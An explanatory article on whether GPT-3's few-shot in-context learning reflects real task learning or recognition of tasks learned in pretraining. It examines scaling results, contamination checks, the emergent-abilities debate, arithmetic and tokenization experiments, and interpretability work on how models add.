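# GPT-3's few-shot in-context learning as evidence of emerging general ability

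## What GPT-3 was and how a prompt sets it a task

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and reported that it could translate sentences, answer trivia questions, add small numbers and unscramble words after reading a few solved examples, with no further training. Researchers call this few-shot in-context learning. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones did. Some people working on AI safety and forecasting thought GPT-3 had learned how to learn, and saw this as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) was nearer. Others answered that the examples mostly indicate which already-learned task the user wants. Researchers have debated and tested this from 2020 to 2026.

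### Next-token prediction

A model of GPT-3's kind works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. For any text it receives, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Lapata, in *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, gives an illustration: after "ICML 2021 is hosted" (ICML is a machine-learning conference), a model might put 20 percent on "online", 12 percent on "virtually" and smaller shares on other words. To write, the program chooses one token, adds it to the end of the text and computes again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

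$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

GPT-3's next-token probabilities depend on its 175 billion parameters, or weights. During pretraining, the model computes these probabilities at each position in a real text, and an algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Each adjustment is called a gradient update. The weights stay fixed after training ends. A prompt, the text a user gives the model to continue, changes what the model computes but doesn't change its weights.

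*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3. Sixty percent of the model's training text came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest came from a second collection of web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. About 93 percent of the words were English. Nobody labelled any of this text by task, but it contains many examples of tasks, because people post questions and answers, corrected sentences and translations on the web.

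OpenAI trained eight models on this mixture, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" usually means the largest, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that uses all its weights on every token. Each of the eight trained on 300 billion tokens, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of size. Each of the first six steps up in size multiplies the parameters by less than three, but the last, from 13 billion to 175 billion, multiplies them by more than thirteen. A sudden jump in the largest model's score therefore may not mean a sudden change in kind, because the series has no models in between that could show a gradual rise.

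All eight models have a context window of 2,048 tokens, which is the most text they can take into account at once. Brown and colleagues give an average of 0.7 words per token, so the window holds about 1,400 words. The instructions, examples, question and answer must all fit inside it.

### Fine-tuning and the three kinds of prompt

Before GPT-3, the usual way to get a pretrained model to do a particular job was fine-tuning, which meant training it further, with gradient updates, on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that job. Fine-tuning often produced strong results, but every new job needed a new dataset, and a model could score well by relying on accidental patterns in a narrow one. Brown and colleagues also compared models with people, who can usually do a new language task after a short instruction or a couple of examples and can switch between tasks in the middle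 of a conversation. They wanted language systems with the "same fluidity and generality".

They did not fine-tune GPT-3 at all. They put the task into the prompt, in one of three ways, which their own illustration (Lapata's lecture reproduces it) shows with a scrap of English-to-French translation. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no solved example:

```
Translate English to French:
cheese =>
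```

A one-shot prompt adds a single demonstration, as researchers call a solved example in a prompt:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
cheese =>
```

A few-shot prompt has several:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
plush giraffe => girafe peluche
cheese =>
```

In all three cases the model continues the text, and a good continuation is "fromage". Fine-tuning could use the same word pairs, but each pair would trigger a gradient update, which would store information about the task in the model's weights. At test time the model would then receive only "cheese =>".

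The prompts in the actual tests were longer than the illustration. For each question, Brown and colleagues generally drew demonstrations at random from the dataset's training portion, typically 10 to 100, which is how many fit in the window. Where the data allowed, they tried several numbers of demonstrations on a separate set of questions and kept the number that worked best. On multiple-choice tests, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers instead of having it write one. On yes-or-no tests, they labeled the answers with meaningful words such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0, which gives a model a hint about the task before it uses any examples.

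The wording also changed between settings. For translation, the few-shot prompts listed sentence pairs joined by an equals sign, while the zero-shot prompt was a question of the form "What is the French translation of [sentence]?" A gap between the two scores therefore combines the effects of the examples and the phrasing. The zero-shot setting is also not always a fair test of ability. Brown and colleagues point out that someone asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know what the table should contain or how to lay it out. A sample table would clarify the task without adding to the person's knowledge of sprinting.

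### The outer and the inner loop

Brown and colleagues describe this arrangement as meta-learning, an older machine learning term for learning to learn. It has two loops. The outer loop is pretraining, a slow and expensive process in which gradient updates build up a broad set of skills in the weights. The inner loop runs each time the model processes a sequence of text, when the model adapts to the task through its activations, the temporary numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. Brown and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean only the inner loop.

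*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* attributes the inner loop to training text in which a single stretch sometimes contains the same small task many times. For example, a web page may list common misspellings, each with its correction. A model that extracts the pattern from the first few lines will predict the later lines better, and gradient updates favour weights that make the next token more probable. The same pattern extraction then works on a list that a researcher has written as a test. The paper cites RL² as structurally similar. In that earlier method from reinforcement learning (training by reward), adaptation also happens in the activations while the weights stay fixed.

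The word "learning" suggests more than "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" claims. A footnote says the paper's terms are "intended to remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch when it reads the prompt or recognizes patterns from its training. The paper uses "meta-learning" because the term covers both possibilities and describes only the two-loop structure. It avoids "zero-shot transfer", which other researchers sometimes used, because that term is confusing for a method that often supplies examples.

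That neutrality is easy to forget when the paper remarks that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grows with model size, "perhaps suggesting that larger models are more proficient meta-learners". Under the paper's definition, this means only that the inner loop helps larger models more, whatever happens in that loop, but a reader who has skipped the footnote will take it to mean that larger models are better at learning new things. *Nested Learning* (2025) observes that the term's original definition covered any language model and any kind of context, including instructions, and that later work restricted it to transformers trained to predict the next token.

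### From a familiar task to a new skill

In their limitations section, Brown and colleagues returned to the question the footnote had left open. They called it an ambiguity in their results and described a spectrum of possible answers.

At one end, the training text already contains demonstrations from the same source and in the same form as those in the test, so the examples in the prompt add almost nothing. A little further along, the model has met the task before, but in another format. GPT-3's developers found a case close to this when they checked the training text for leaked test questions. The text contained 132 of the 273 problems in the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, though in a different layout from the one they used.

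Further along still, the model has a general skill and adapts it to a particular style. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gives question answering as an example. Another illustration is LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. An ordinary language model has no indication that the passage ends after one more word, so it also assigns probability to continuations that would run on. Demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank format indicate that the answer is exactly one word. The model's ability to understand English and follow the story comes from pretraining, while the examples specify the form of the answer.

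At the far end the model acquires a skill that it did not have in any form.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggests that GPT-3 might fall at different points, depending on the task, between learning from the prompt and using what it learned in pretraining. It says GPT-3 must have learned translation in pretraining, although possibly from text very different from the test. This is hard to dispute, because the few-shot translation prompts held 64 sentence pairs, a page or two of text, which is too little to teach the vocabulary of French. Unscrambling words (such as recovering "reciprocal" from its letters with stray punctuation between them) and using a made-up word after reading its definition seem, according to the paper, "especially likely" to be new learning.

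That second placement is weaker because it rests on a guess that the 300 billion tokens of training text contained no such puzzles, which Brown and colleagues conceded they could not confirm. A made-up word is new to the model, but many dictionaries follow a definition with a sample sentence, so the task may be familiar even when the word is not. Brown and colleagues added that it is also unclear how much people learn from scratch.

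### Task location and task learning

Later writers turned the two ends of the spectrum into competing explanations. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) examined cases in which GPT-3 did better with a well-worded prompt and no examples than with examples. They concluded that the examples in those cases were "locating an already learned task rather than meta-learning". On this explanation, called task location, the examples identify a task that the model learned in pretraining, and the model then does it as well as it already could. On the other, called task learning, the examples supply a mapping from inputs to outputs that the model did not learn in pretraining.

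*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) made the contrast precise enough to test by distinguishing task recognition from task learning. By their definition, task recognition can work even when the demonstrations have wrong answers, because the model only needs to identify the task. In a prompt from Lapata's lecture, "Subpar acting" is labelled "negative", "Beautiful film" is labelled "positive", and the model must label "Amazing". Any model trained on a few thousand film reviews can do this once it identifies the task as judging sentiment. Task learning is needed if the labels are instead "foo" for reviews that mention a person and "bar" for all others, because the model could not have learned that rule from reading reviews and has to get it from the examples.

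Much of the theory of in-context learning formalizes task location. In a simple version, with D for the demonstrations, x for the new input, y for the answer and t for a task represented in pretraining,

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_{t}P(t\mid x,D)\,P(y\mid x,t)$$

The demonstrations change only the first factor, the probability that t is the task at hand, and not the second, which describes how the model performs task t once that task is identified. Task learning in the strict sense would mean answering well on a task that is missing from the sum.

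The formula also shows where the two readings become hard to tell apart. If the tasks in the sum are a few hundred separate items, such as "translate into French" and "label the sentiment", then choosing among them is only recognition. But if the sum runs over every rule of the form y = wx, one for each value of w, then choosing the right w from examples amounts to fitting a line, which most people would call learning. So part of the disagreement is over how finely to count tasks. The "foo" and "bar" rule is ambiguous in the same way, because it links labels to meanings in a new way but relies on an existing ability to notice a person in a sentence. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) allows for such cases in its theory, in which demonstrations can retrieve tasks from pretraining, similar tasks, or combinations of them. The two processes can also coexist in one model. Wang, Tang and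 colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, treat them as separate abilities and report that they compete during pretraining.

How general GPT-3's ability is depends on whether it learns new tasks from the examples in a prompt or only locates tasks it learned in pretraining. If it only locates tasks, the set of tasks it can do was fixed when pretraining ended. Steeper few-shot gains in larger models would then mean that those models had learned more tasks or could locate them more easily, and no examples, however good, would enable GPT-3 to do a job that nobody had written about. If it learns tasks from the prompt, a user could show it a particular office's procedures and have it follow them, much as a new employee would. Growth of that ability with model size would be a reason to expect scale alone to produce more general systems. This possibility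 interested forecasters in 2020.

The difference between recognizing a task from training and learning a new one from the prompt matters a little less than it may seem. A model that had learned enough tasks in training could do a lot of ordinary work without learning new ones, and Brown and colleagues thought that even organizing diverse tasks in training and identifying them afterwards would be an advance. Learning from a prompt, even when it is real, is also narrower than human learning. In GPT-3 it had to fit into about 1,400 words, and the model kept none of it for the next prompt.

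Higher scores with more examples don't show whether a model is learning a task from the prompt or getting better at recognizing one it learned in pretraining, since either would raise scores. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) repeat this warning in *When Context Sticks*, noting that strong in-context performance does not necessarily mean a model got the task from the examples. Better evidence comes from tasks the model could not have learned in pretraining, or from prompts whose examples call for a different answer than its prior knowledge does.

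## How few-shot scores rose with model size on 42 benchmarks

Brown and colleagues summarized their results in a chart that averages GPT-3's scores on 42 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. It plots accuracy, the percentage of questions a model gets right, against the number of parameters. Three lines show the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot averages. All three rise with size, and the few-shot line rises fastest.

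The paper doesn't list the 42 benchmarks. Its full results table has 41 rows marked as accuracy, and a plain average of those rows shows the same pattern:

| Parameters | Zero-shot average | Few-shot average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 23.3 | 25.1 | 1.8 |
| 13 billion | 33.9 | 43.1 | 9.2 |
| 175 billion | 42.4 | 57.2 | 14.8 |

According to the chart's caption, the faster rise demonstrates that larger models are "more proficient at in-context learning". In the main text, Brown and colleagues use the more cautious "perhaps suggesting" and warn that the chart is not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

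The warning is justified, because the average mixes very different tests. Fifteen of the 41 rows are arithmetic problems or letter puzzles, and they account for about four-fifths of the gap's growth as model size increases from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. The average gap on those 15 rows doubles, from 12.4 to 24.8 points. On the other 26, which test language, knowledge and everyday reasoning, it rises from 7.4 to 9.0 points, growing on 15 tests and shrinking on 10.

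### What the examples added on particular tests

TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions, such as who painted "Nude Descending a Staircase". The largest model answered 64.3 percent correctly with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with 64. The 64-example score was better than that of any fine-tuned model that also answered without looking anything up. The facts, like GPT-3's French vocabulary, had to come from pretraining, but the examples could show that a short name was enough. The few-shot lead over the score with no examples shrank from 15.7 points in the second-largest model to 6.9 in the largest, the opposite of the pattern in the chart.

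The examples made little difference on CoQA, a test of conversation about a passage. GPT-3's F1 score was 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with five. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, so CoQA is not part of the accuracy average. The paper's sample CoQA prompt contains three earlier questions and answers from the same conversation, so even a "zero-shot" prompt of this kind shows the model what an answer looks like.

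SAT analogies, from the American college entrance exam, fit the caption better. Each question gives a pair of words, such as "lull is to trust", and asks which of five other pairs has the same relation. GPT-3 scored 53.7 percent with no examples, 59.1 with one and 65.2 with 20, while college applicants had averaged 57 percent. The 20 examples added less than a point for the 13-billion-parameter model and 11.5 points for the largest. None of them contains the answer to the next question, so the larger model was getting something more general from them. It could still have been recognizing a familiar task, because the sample prompt has no instruction and the examples make it clear that the words belong to an analogy test, which people often post online.

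Examples barely helped on two other tests. In ANLI, the model reads a passage and judges whether a statement about it is true, false or neither, so guessing scores about 33 percent. With 50 examples, GPT-3 scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 percent on the test's three parts. In WiC, the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50 percent. With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 55.3 percent on the development questions and 49.4 percent on the official test. The examples repeatedly showed the simple answer format for each test, but they didn't supply the skill, which the model had apparently not learned in pretraining.

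### Test questions in the training text

A model can also score well because its training text included the test questions, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI tried to remove benchmark questions from the training text before pretraining, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues therefore estimated the effect afterwards. They flagged test questions that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the training text, then compared the score on each full benchmark with the score on its unflagged questions.

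On a quarter of the benchmarks, the researchers flagged more than half the questions as possibly present in GPT-3's training data, but most scores barely changed when the flagged questions were removed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, they flagged 29 percent of the questions, and the score was 3 points lower on the rest. A much smaller model, with less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so they suspected that the flagged questions were just easier, though they couldn't prove it. They put an asterisk beside the PIQA result and left out some other benchmarks.

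This makes it unlikely that memorized answers produced the overall pattern. But it has little bearing on whether GPT-3 learned the tasks from its prompts, because the check was for copied questions, not familiar kinds of question. A website with thousands of other trivia questions would pass the check, but a model could have learned from it how a trivia quiz works.

### How the gap could grow without better learning

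Suppose a test suite has 40 tasks, of which a small model learned 10 in pretraining and a large model learned 30. Each model recognizes half the tasks it learned when given no examples, and all of them when given examples. The small model then does 5 tasks without examples and 10 with them, while the large model does 15 and 30. Examples add 15 tasks for the large model and only 5 for the small one because the large model learned three times as many tasks in pretraining. Neither model learned a task from its prompt, and both are equally good at recognizing the tasks they know.

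Larger models may also be better at recognizing the task from examples. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, adding examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7 to 22.0 percent and raised the largest model's from 76.2 to 86.4 percent. The ability to use examples clearly improved with size, but here the examples mainly showed that the answer should be one word.

Low zero-shot scores can widen the gap too. All eight models scored zero on WiC without examples, although always answering "yes" would get about half the questions right. Such a score must come from the way the prompt and the scoring worked together, and it is almost no evidence of whether the models could compare meanings. WiC alone adds about 2 points to the largest model's average gap on the 26 language and knowledge tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the gap grew from 4 points to 17 at the last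 step in size because the few-shot score rose by 7.3 points and the zero-shot score fell by 5.7. Later experiments with translation prompts suggest that better wording might have recovered some of that loss.

### How exact-match scoring produces a jump

The choice of score matters as well. Under exact-match scoring, an answer counts only if all of it is right. If an answer has *n* tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of a fully correct answer is

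$$P(\text{correct answer})=p^n$$

For a ten-token answer, steady improvement per token looks like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of right tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

A researcher who looked only at the last column would see almost no change and then a steep rise. On a 50-question test, the first two models would most likely score zero.

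The same calculation applies to the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores. Suppose examples add 5 percentage points to a model's chance of getting each token right, whatever the model's size. The exact-match score then rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent for a model that starts at 50 percent per token, and from 34.9 to 59.9 percent for one that starts at 90 percent. The measured benefit is a fraction of a point for the first model and 25 points for the second, although the examples helped both equally with each token.

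This is relevant to the 15 arithmetic and letter tasks, because GPT-3 had to write the whole answer correctly, but it probably explains only part of the growth in their scores. The answer to a short sum may be only one or two tokens long, and with two tokens the benefit in the same calculation goes from about 5 points to 9. The formula also doesn't apply directly to multiple-choice tests such as the SAT analogies, though a different threshold can have a similar effect there, since a question switches from wrong to right when the correct option's score overtakes the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score can rise smoothly with the logarithm of model size while a pass-or-fail measure jumps from 0 to 1 as the score crosses a threshold.

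### The dispute over emergent abilities

Such jumps were debated more widely after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) applied the term "emergent" to abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a few-shot ability counts as emergent if models score no better than chance up to a certain scale and then well above it. If such jumps are real, nobody can predict a large model's abilities by extrapolating from smaller ones.

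Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of metric, as the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. When they replaced accuracy with token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn a model's answer into the correct one, the sharp jump became a smooth and predictable improvement. They also found that most metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, showed no emergence, and they produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing how to measure them.

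The survey disputes that the abilities had "evaporated", because edit distance rewards answers that look right. For example, 95 times 45 is 4,275. The answers 4,276 and 1,275 each have one wrong digit, so they score equally well digit by digit, though the second is off by 3,000. A smooth edit-distance curve may show that a model is getting better at producing plausible digits, but it doesn't establish that the model is gradually learning to multiply. Still, the curve gives forecasters some warning that accuracy may soon rise, which accuracy alone doesn't.

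*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already addressed part of this objection. It reports three BIG-Bench tasks, all requiring written answers, on which the jump remained under several metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU, which compares short runs of words with a reference text. Exact matching therefore can't be the whole explanation. But three tasks are a small sample, and partial credit isn't always a smooth measure, since BLEU gives little credit until several words in a row are right.

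A later reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), objects to their use of the Brier score on multiple-choice tests. This score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. If there are four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100 percent on the first has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always puts 25 percent on every option scores 0.75, although both ignore the question and would get a quarter of the answers right. The score can therefore improve smoothly as a model becomes less overconfident, before it can tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper makes a similar objection to scoring only the probability of the correct option, because that probability can rise while the wrong options become more likely too.

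Even a real jump in scores doesn't show what the larger model has gained. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that some abilities attributed to emergence can be broken down into memory, knowledge of language and "task inference from examples in the prompt". If so, a model might start to succeed at a task because it can now infer the task from the examples. That would be an important practical change, but it would leave open whether GPT-3's few-shot scores reflect recognizing a known task or working out a new rule.

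More recent experiments suggest that some abilities do appear abruptly, and that chance affects when. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites a study from the same year by Zhao and colleagues, which compared models of the same size with different random starting weights. On many tasks, some models succeeded reliably and others failed completely, and the share that succeeded rose with model size. A harsh metric alone doesn't easily explain this split, since one would expect many models to score in between.

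The 2026 paper followed five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with ten random starts for each size. It found that abilities appeared suddenly during training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task needed, meaning which earlier tokens to draw on at each point in the text. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to GPT-3. If it does, a smooth average over many training runs could hide a sudden change in each run. In that case, some of the difference between OpenAI's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models could be luck, because OpenAI trained only one model at each size.

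## Arithmetic as a test of calculation against memory

Arithmetic helps researchers separate calculation from memory because they can make up problems that probably nobody has written down before. One of OpenAI's sample questions for GPT-3 was 40,649 minus 78,746. The answer, −38,097, is unlikely to appear next to those two numbers anywhere on the web, so a model that gets it right has probably worked it out.

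Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests, each with 2,000 random problems. Eight of them cover addition and subtraction, with numbers of up to two, three, four or five digits. The ninth is multiplication of numbers below 100, and the tenth combines three single-digit numbers, as in 6 + (4 × 8). The questions use ordinary words, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and an answer counts only if it is exactly right. The few-shot prompts contain 50 solved problems of the same kind. These are the percentages of problems the two largest models solved:

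| Test | 13 billion parameters, 50 examples | 175 billion, no examples | 175 billion, one example | 175 billion, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 55.5 | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 52.4 | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 8.4 | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 9.2 | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 0.4 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
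| Four-digit subtraction | 0.4 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 7.1 | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Three single digits | 10.0 | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

Most of the improvement came with the last increase in model size. On three-digit addition with 50 examples, the six smallest models all scored below 1 percent, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8.4 percent and the largest scored 80.4 percent. The underlying ability may have improved more gradually than the scores did, because only exact matches counted as correct and the largest model was much bigger than the next largest.

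### The search for memorized sums

A model that had memorized the answers could score well without calculating. To check for this, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit test problems in two forms, one with the arithmetic sign and an equals sign and one with the operation in words, such as "556 plus 497". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Given 50 examples, GPT-3 solved about 1,600 of the additions and 1,880 of the subtractions, so memorizing problems in those forms can explain very few of its right answers.

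The search would have missed the same fact in any other form, such as "add 497 to 556", a column of figures on an invoice or a table with no plus signs. It also left out two-digit sums, on which GPT-3 did best. Only 10,000 two-digit additions are possible, compared with a million three-digit ones. At ten tokens each, all 10,000 would fill 100,000 tokens, about one three-millionth of the text GPT-3 trained on. A few websites with school worksheets could include most of them. The perfect score on two-digit addition is therefore weak evidence of calculation, much weaker than the three-digit scores.

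### Missed carries

Brown and colleagues had a second reason to think GPT-3 was calculating. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake people make when they work out a sum. Recalling complete sums from memory would not explain this mistake.

But a model can fail to carry digits without having learned to add. *Learning to Execute* (2014), which trained an older kind of neural network to predict the output of short computer programs, describes a shortcut in which the model memorizes small sums and adds each column separately. For 556 + 497, the columns come to 9, 14 and 13. A model that keeps only the last digit of each gets 943 instead of 1,053, but it still gets every sum that involves no carrying right.

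It is possible to work out how far this shortcut would go. Two random digits add up to less than 10 in 55 cases out of 100. Suppose a program writes out the leftmost column in full and drops every carry from the columns to its right. Its chance of getting an *n*-digit addition right is then

$$P(\text{correct})=0.55^{\,n-1}$$

| Digits | Program that never carries | GPT-3 with 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
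| 2 | 55% | 100% |
| 3 | 30% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 17% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 9% | 9.3% |

GPT-3 must have got most of the carries right on two- and three-digit sums, because a program that ignored them would have done far worse. On five-digit sums it did about as well as such a program. The five-digit score is therefore no evidence of a general method for addition, though it doesn't show that GPT-3 ignored carries, since its errors could have had other causes. Some later models had similar trouble. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports that carrying mistakes made up 64 percent of the wrong sums from Llemma and 74 percent of those from Zephyr, both open models.

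### What the examples added

GPT-3 solved 76.9 percent of the two-digit additions with no examples. On nine of the ten tests, the largest model without examples did better than every smaller model with 50 examples. The exception was the test with three single digits, where it scored 9.75 percent and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 9.95. The 50 solved problems gave the small models as much information as the large one, but most of the small models could make almost no use of them. Most of the skill must therefore have been in the largest model's weights before it read the prompt.

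The 13-billion-parameter model's scores also suggest that it did not learn addition from the examples. It solved 15.4 percent of two-digit additions with no examples, 73.0 percent with one and only 55.5 percent with 50. One solved sum contains no explanation of carrying, and a model learning addition from the examples should do better with 50 than with one.

GPT-J-6B, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, shows the same effect more starkly. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested it on adding numbers below 100 to numbers up to 50. It scored 1.6 percent with no examples, 88.2 percent with two and 88.6 percent with sixteen. Two examples can show the model that a bare number should follow the question, though they can't teach it to add.

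Razeghi and colleagues then replaced "plus" with "#", so the model had to infer from the solved problems that "#" meant addition. GPT-J scored 7.8 percent with two examples and 26.2 percent with sixteen, still far below its scores when the question used the word "plus". People would see the rule in a couple of lines, but GPT-J, which could already add, often failed to connect the examples to that skill. Locating the task can therefore be difficult in itself, and a low few-shot score doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill.

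GPT-3's results on longer sums fit task location less well. On two-digit addition, the first example produced 98 percent of the total gain from 50 examples. That share fell to 68 percent on three-digit addition, 47 percent on four-digit addition and 32 percent on five-digit addition. If the examples had only identified the task, one should have been nearly enough at every length, because the question has the same form. The other 49 seem to have made the largest model better at adding long numbers. They may have made an unreliable procedure slightly more accurate at each digit, which would produce a larger gain on whole answers because every digit must be correct. This would be a real improvement in the model's addition, even though the examples didn't teach it addition from nothing.

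### How tokens cut up numbers

GPT-3 also had a difficulty with numbers that people don't have. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, used byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. Common strings of digits end up with their own tokens and others don't. For example, 710 may have its own token while 711 does not (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). GPT-3's tokenizer also split four-digit numbers in different places, so the hundreds digit wasn't always at the same position in a token.

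OpenAI made this more regular in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. But people group digits from the right when they use commas, and that grouping lines up the place values. The bars here mark the divisions between groups of digits, with the commas themselves left out:

```
No commas:    830|208|0   +   352|945|6   =   118|315|36
With commas:  8|302|080   +   3|529|456   =   11|831|536
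```

Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, after eight solved examples. Adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so familiarity with commas wasn't the main reason. Extra spaces, which gave the model more tokens without changing the grouping, didn't help. The number of examples mattered much less than the commas. Going from one to eight raised GPT-3.5's score by about 7 points without commas and 2 with them.

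The errors followed the token boundaries too. When the numbers were written without commas and the answer had more digits than either of them, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25 percent right. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. Singh and Strouse took this error pattern as a sign of a systematic but flawed procedure, because a model that loosely matched each sum to similar ones from its training would be unlikely to get the same digit wrong so consistently.

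The same problem may have lowered GPT-3's scores in 2020. It did better on three-digit subtraction than on three-digit addition, which would be odd for a person. About half of the additions have four-digit answers and none of the subtractions do, so the extra digit may be part of the reason. Early users also reported that putting commas in numbers improved GPT-3's arithmetic. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B can have the same difficulty. It also groups digits in threes from the left, and *IGC* (2025), which attaches a calculator to that model, points out that the token containing the units digit then depends on the number's length.

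### Common numbers and rare numbers

A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24. Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J's multiplication accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between those two numbers. They suspected the difference came from how often each number appears in the training text. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-3's training text, but GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes, so they could count how often each number appeared.

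They compared the model's accuracy on problems with the most common numbers and on problems with the least common:

$$\Delta=\text{Acc}(\text{most frequent }10\%)-\text{Acc}(\text{least frequent }10\%)$$

With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J solved 35.9 percent of the multiplication problems, but its accuracy was 77.6 points higher when the first number was common than when it was rare. On addition, it solved 88.2 percent, and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared on the order of millions of times in the training data.

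The researchers also counted how often the first number and the correct answer appeared within a few words of each other. On addition, the accuracy gap between common and rare pairs grew from 21.9 points with two examples to 31.0 with sixteen, although overall accuracy barely changed. On the "#" version, it grew from 28.3 to 49.9 points. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the examples directed the model to patterns in its training text. They also criticize OpenAI's search for memorized sums, because a search for whole problems can't detect an effect that depends on single numbers or pairs.

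This is a correlation, and Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Round and small numbers are common in text but also easier to multiply, so some of the gap would probably appear even in a model that used a proper method. In the same study, GPT-J showed no gap between common and rare numbers when it converted decades to years, and it reached 100 percent accuracy with sixteen examples. That task only requires adding a zero to the end, a rule simple enough for the model to apply to any number. Accuracy on multiplication seems to have depended much more on the particular numbers.

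### How trained models add

All of this evidence comes from models' answers, but since 2024 several groups have examined the computation inside open models to see how they produce answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers and answers small enough to be single tokens. They left examples out of the prompt to isolate the parts of the model that do arithmetic.

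Their main method was activation patching. They ran the model on one problem, replaced one component's output with the output it had produced on a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A large change means the component is important to the calculation. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the components they picked out accounted for 96 percent of its performance by their measure. Within each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (single numbers that the layer computes), or 1.5 percent of the layer's total, were enough to get the answers right.

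Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of every number in that range. Others were active when the first number was even or when both were odd. Each rule is too crude to produce an answer alone, but together they can. For 226 − 68, suppose one group of neurons raises the probability of numbers from 150 to 180, another does so for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158 is in all three sets.

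Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They tested it by switching off the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, on problems that the rule covered, and by less on other problems. The model didn't fail completely because it could usually use other rules. When it got a sum wrong in normal use, the relevant neurons were usually present but gave the correct answer too little support. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign of an earlier, different method.

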